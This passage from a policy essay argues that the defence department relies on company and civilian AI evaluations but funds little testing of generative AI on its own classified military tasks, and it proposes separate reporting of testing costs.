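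The counterargument is that the defence department does not have to pay for all the testing itself. AI companies test their own models, often on a scale that no university could match. NIST's AI centre evaluates commercial models, and AISI gives its testing software away. If a company finds that its model invents facts and fixes the problem, every military user of that model benefits. Repeating all of this work would be wasteful.

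That reply is largely right for general abilities. A bank and an air force can use the same model to write code, and a better statistical method works for both. The defence department can use NIST's guidance and AISI's software for free.

The argument is much less convincing for military tasks. A company can't check summaries of secret reports that it isn't allowed to read, and it has little commercial reason to study how tired analysts on a ship use its product. It also has an interest in the results, so although its tests may be honest and thorough, the buyer still needs someone else to confirm the claims that matter most to it. Civilian institutes test for other things. NIST's AI centre mostly examines whether a model could help someone attack the country, and a model that passes may still be a poor assistant for an intelligence officer.

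NSF says AI Forge is based on the premise that research done before companies start to compete can speed up adoption by industry and government. Such research is a sensible use of public money, but it produces methods for others to apply. Someone in the department must still build the mission benchmarks, keep them secret, replace the bad questions and pay experts to mark the answers. Mystic Depot, the programme closest to that work, has no public budget.

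More money would not solve this immediately, because few people understand both language models and military testing, and the basic methods for judging long answers remain unsettled. Some programmes may be paying for good tests out of their own development budgets, so the public figures can't establish how much the department spends on testing. They show only that it has announced little money for repeated testing of generative AI on its own tasks. The department could remove much of the uncertainty by having each AI programme report its testing costs separately.
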